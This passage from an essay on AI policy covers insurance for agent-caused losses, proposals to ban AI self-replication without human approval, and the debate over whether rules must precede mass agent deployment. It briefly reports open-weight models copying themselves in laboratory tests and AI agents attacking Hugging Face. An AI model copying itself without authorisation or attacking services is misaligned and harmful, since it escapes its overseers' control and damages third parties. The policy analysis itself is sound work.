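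*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Most insurance against damage by AI agents is currently unintentional, because policies written for other risks happen not to exclude such damage. Trout and colleagues want insurers to write explicit policies and to track how much of their business depends on each AI provider. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of a provider's model. Insurers could also specify which losses share a cause, so that a contract treats them as one event with one limit.

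Higher premiums for customers of the most popular model would encourage some to choose another. Exclusions protect insurers but leave customers to bear the losses. Trout and colleagues fear that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy trillions if insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They propose shared funds, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees for the largest losses. The lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, so he stands to gain from a larger market, but this does not affect the arithmetic of shared losses.

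Some scientists want an international ban on uncontrolled copying. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and a number of organisations asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, and gave self-replication as an example.

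A ban on AI systems that can replicate themselves is already hard to enforce, because several open-weight models have done so in laboratory tests. A ban on letting systems replicate without permission is more practical. Governments could require developers to isolate the systems they test, log every new instance, and shut down any that no person had authorised. Other countries would still need a way to check compliance, and inspecting data centres seems more feasible than searching for copied files.

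### Whether the rules must come first

Many of these proposals depend on an argument about time:

1. A developer can start a very large number of capable instances within days.
2. Those instances could do serious harm before governments can respond.
3. Rules against the harm therefore have to exist before the instances start.

The first premise is true for thousands of agents, as the Navier–Stokes run showed. Whether it is true for millions of the most capable agents depends on the cost of running them. Ord's calculation suggests that few copies may be available at first.

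The second premise is also plausible. California's law took effect about a year after it was introduced in January 2025. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began more than four years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, lasted about three days. Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI noticed the attack, and did so without waiting for a new law. The premise therefore has to be about harm that companies and victims cannot contain themselves. The July incident is an example of how such harm might begin, but it is not evidence of how likely that harm is.

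To show how speed affects decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. They argue that some solutions only work if people begin early. For example, a country already far ahead in AI has little reason to promise to share power, while countries that do not yet know who will lead may all prefer such a promise. Preparation can also mean removing delays. American regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine for emergency use almost a month after its trial results were announced, possibly in part because they had to give 15 days' public notice of the meeting.

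Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that people can write useful rules before they have seen the problem. The history of the AI Act gives some reason to doubt this. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one only after such models had become widely known. They then chose a threshold based on training just before developers found another way to increase capability.

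In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against haste. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products that use them and from adopting those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to change their layout and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and existing safety rules apply. On this view, society will have time to observe problems and respond.

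Narayanan and Kapoor also think early restrictions could do harm. A law that confines advanced AI to a few licensed companies concentrates power, reduces competition and leaves many people dependent on the same few systems. Fewer researchers can then look for faults. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences that work against many kinds of attack and collecting better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

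Internal use is the main difficulty for this argument. An AI company can give its research to its own agents without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI systems did 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. This is the company's own measurement, but it describes adoption over months instead of decades. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also being used internally, and most of them ran a model that OpenAI had not released.

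Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Narayanan also argues progress will be slow because AI systems will need data from the real world, which takes time to collect. Tom Davidson replied that this matters less for AI research, because AI companies produce the relevant data as they work. Both could be right if AI improves quickly at writing software and much more slowly at running a hospital. Governments would then have years to write rules for AI in hospitals, but not for the companies' own research.

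Transformer also asked whether companies were hiding models far better than their public ones. Most researchers thought the best internal models were only one release ahead, since companies need to show investors their progress. Davidson expected this to change once internal systems did most of the research, because a company might then gain more by keeping its best model to itself. People could then learn little from slow public adoption about what the company's agents were doing.

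Preparing rules now but applying them only when specific evidence appears can limit the cost of regulating too early. Chan and colleagues take this approach. Suppose a limit on automated research would cost $50 billion in delayed benefits, and the conditions for imposing it have a 5% chance of arising. Waiting for those conditions has an expected cost of $2.5 billion plus the expense of preparation, compared with $50 billion for imposing the limit now. The saving depends on choosing conditions that appear early enough and do not cause false alarms.

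Most of that evidence would come from inside AI companies, so governments cannot wait to see it before requiring companies to report it. This part of the urgency argument fits much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since they also want better information about how people use AI and where it fails. They disagree more sharply with Chan and colleagues over limits on development, which are costly if the danger is distant but may come too late if governments wait until the danger is visible.
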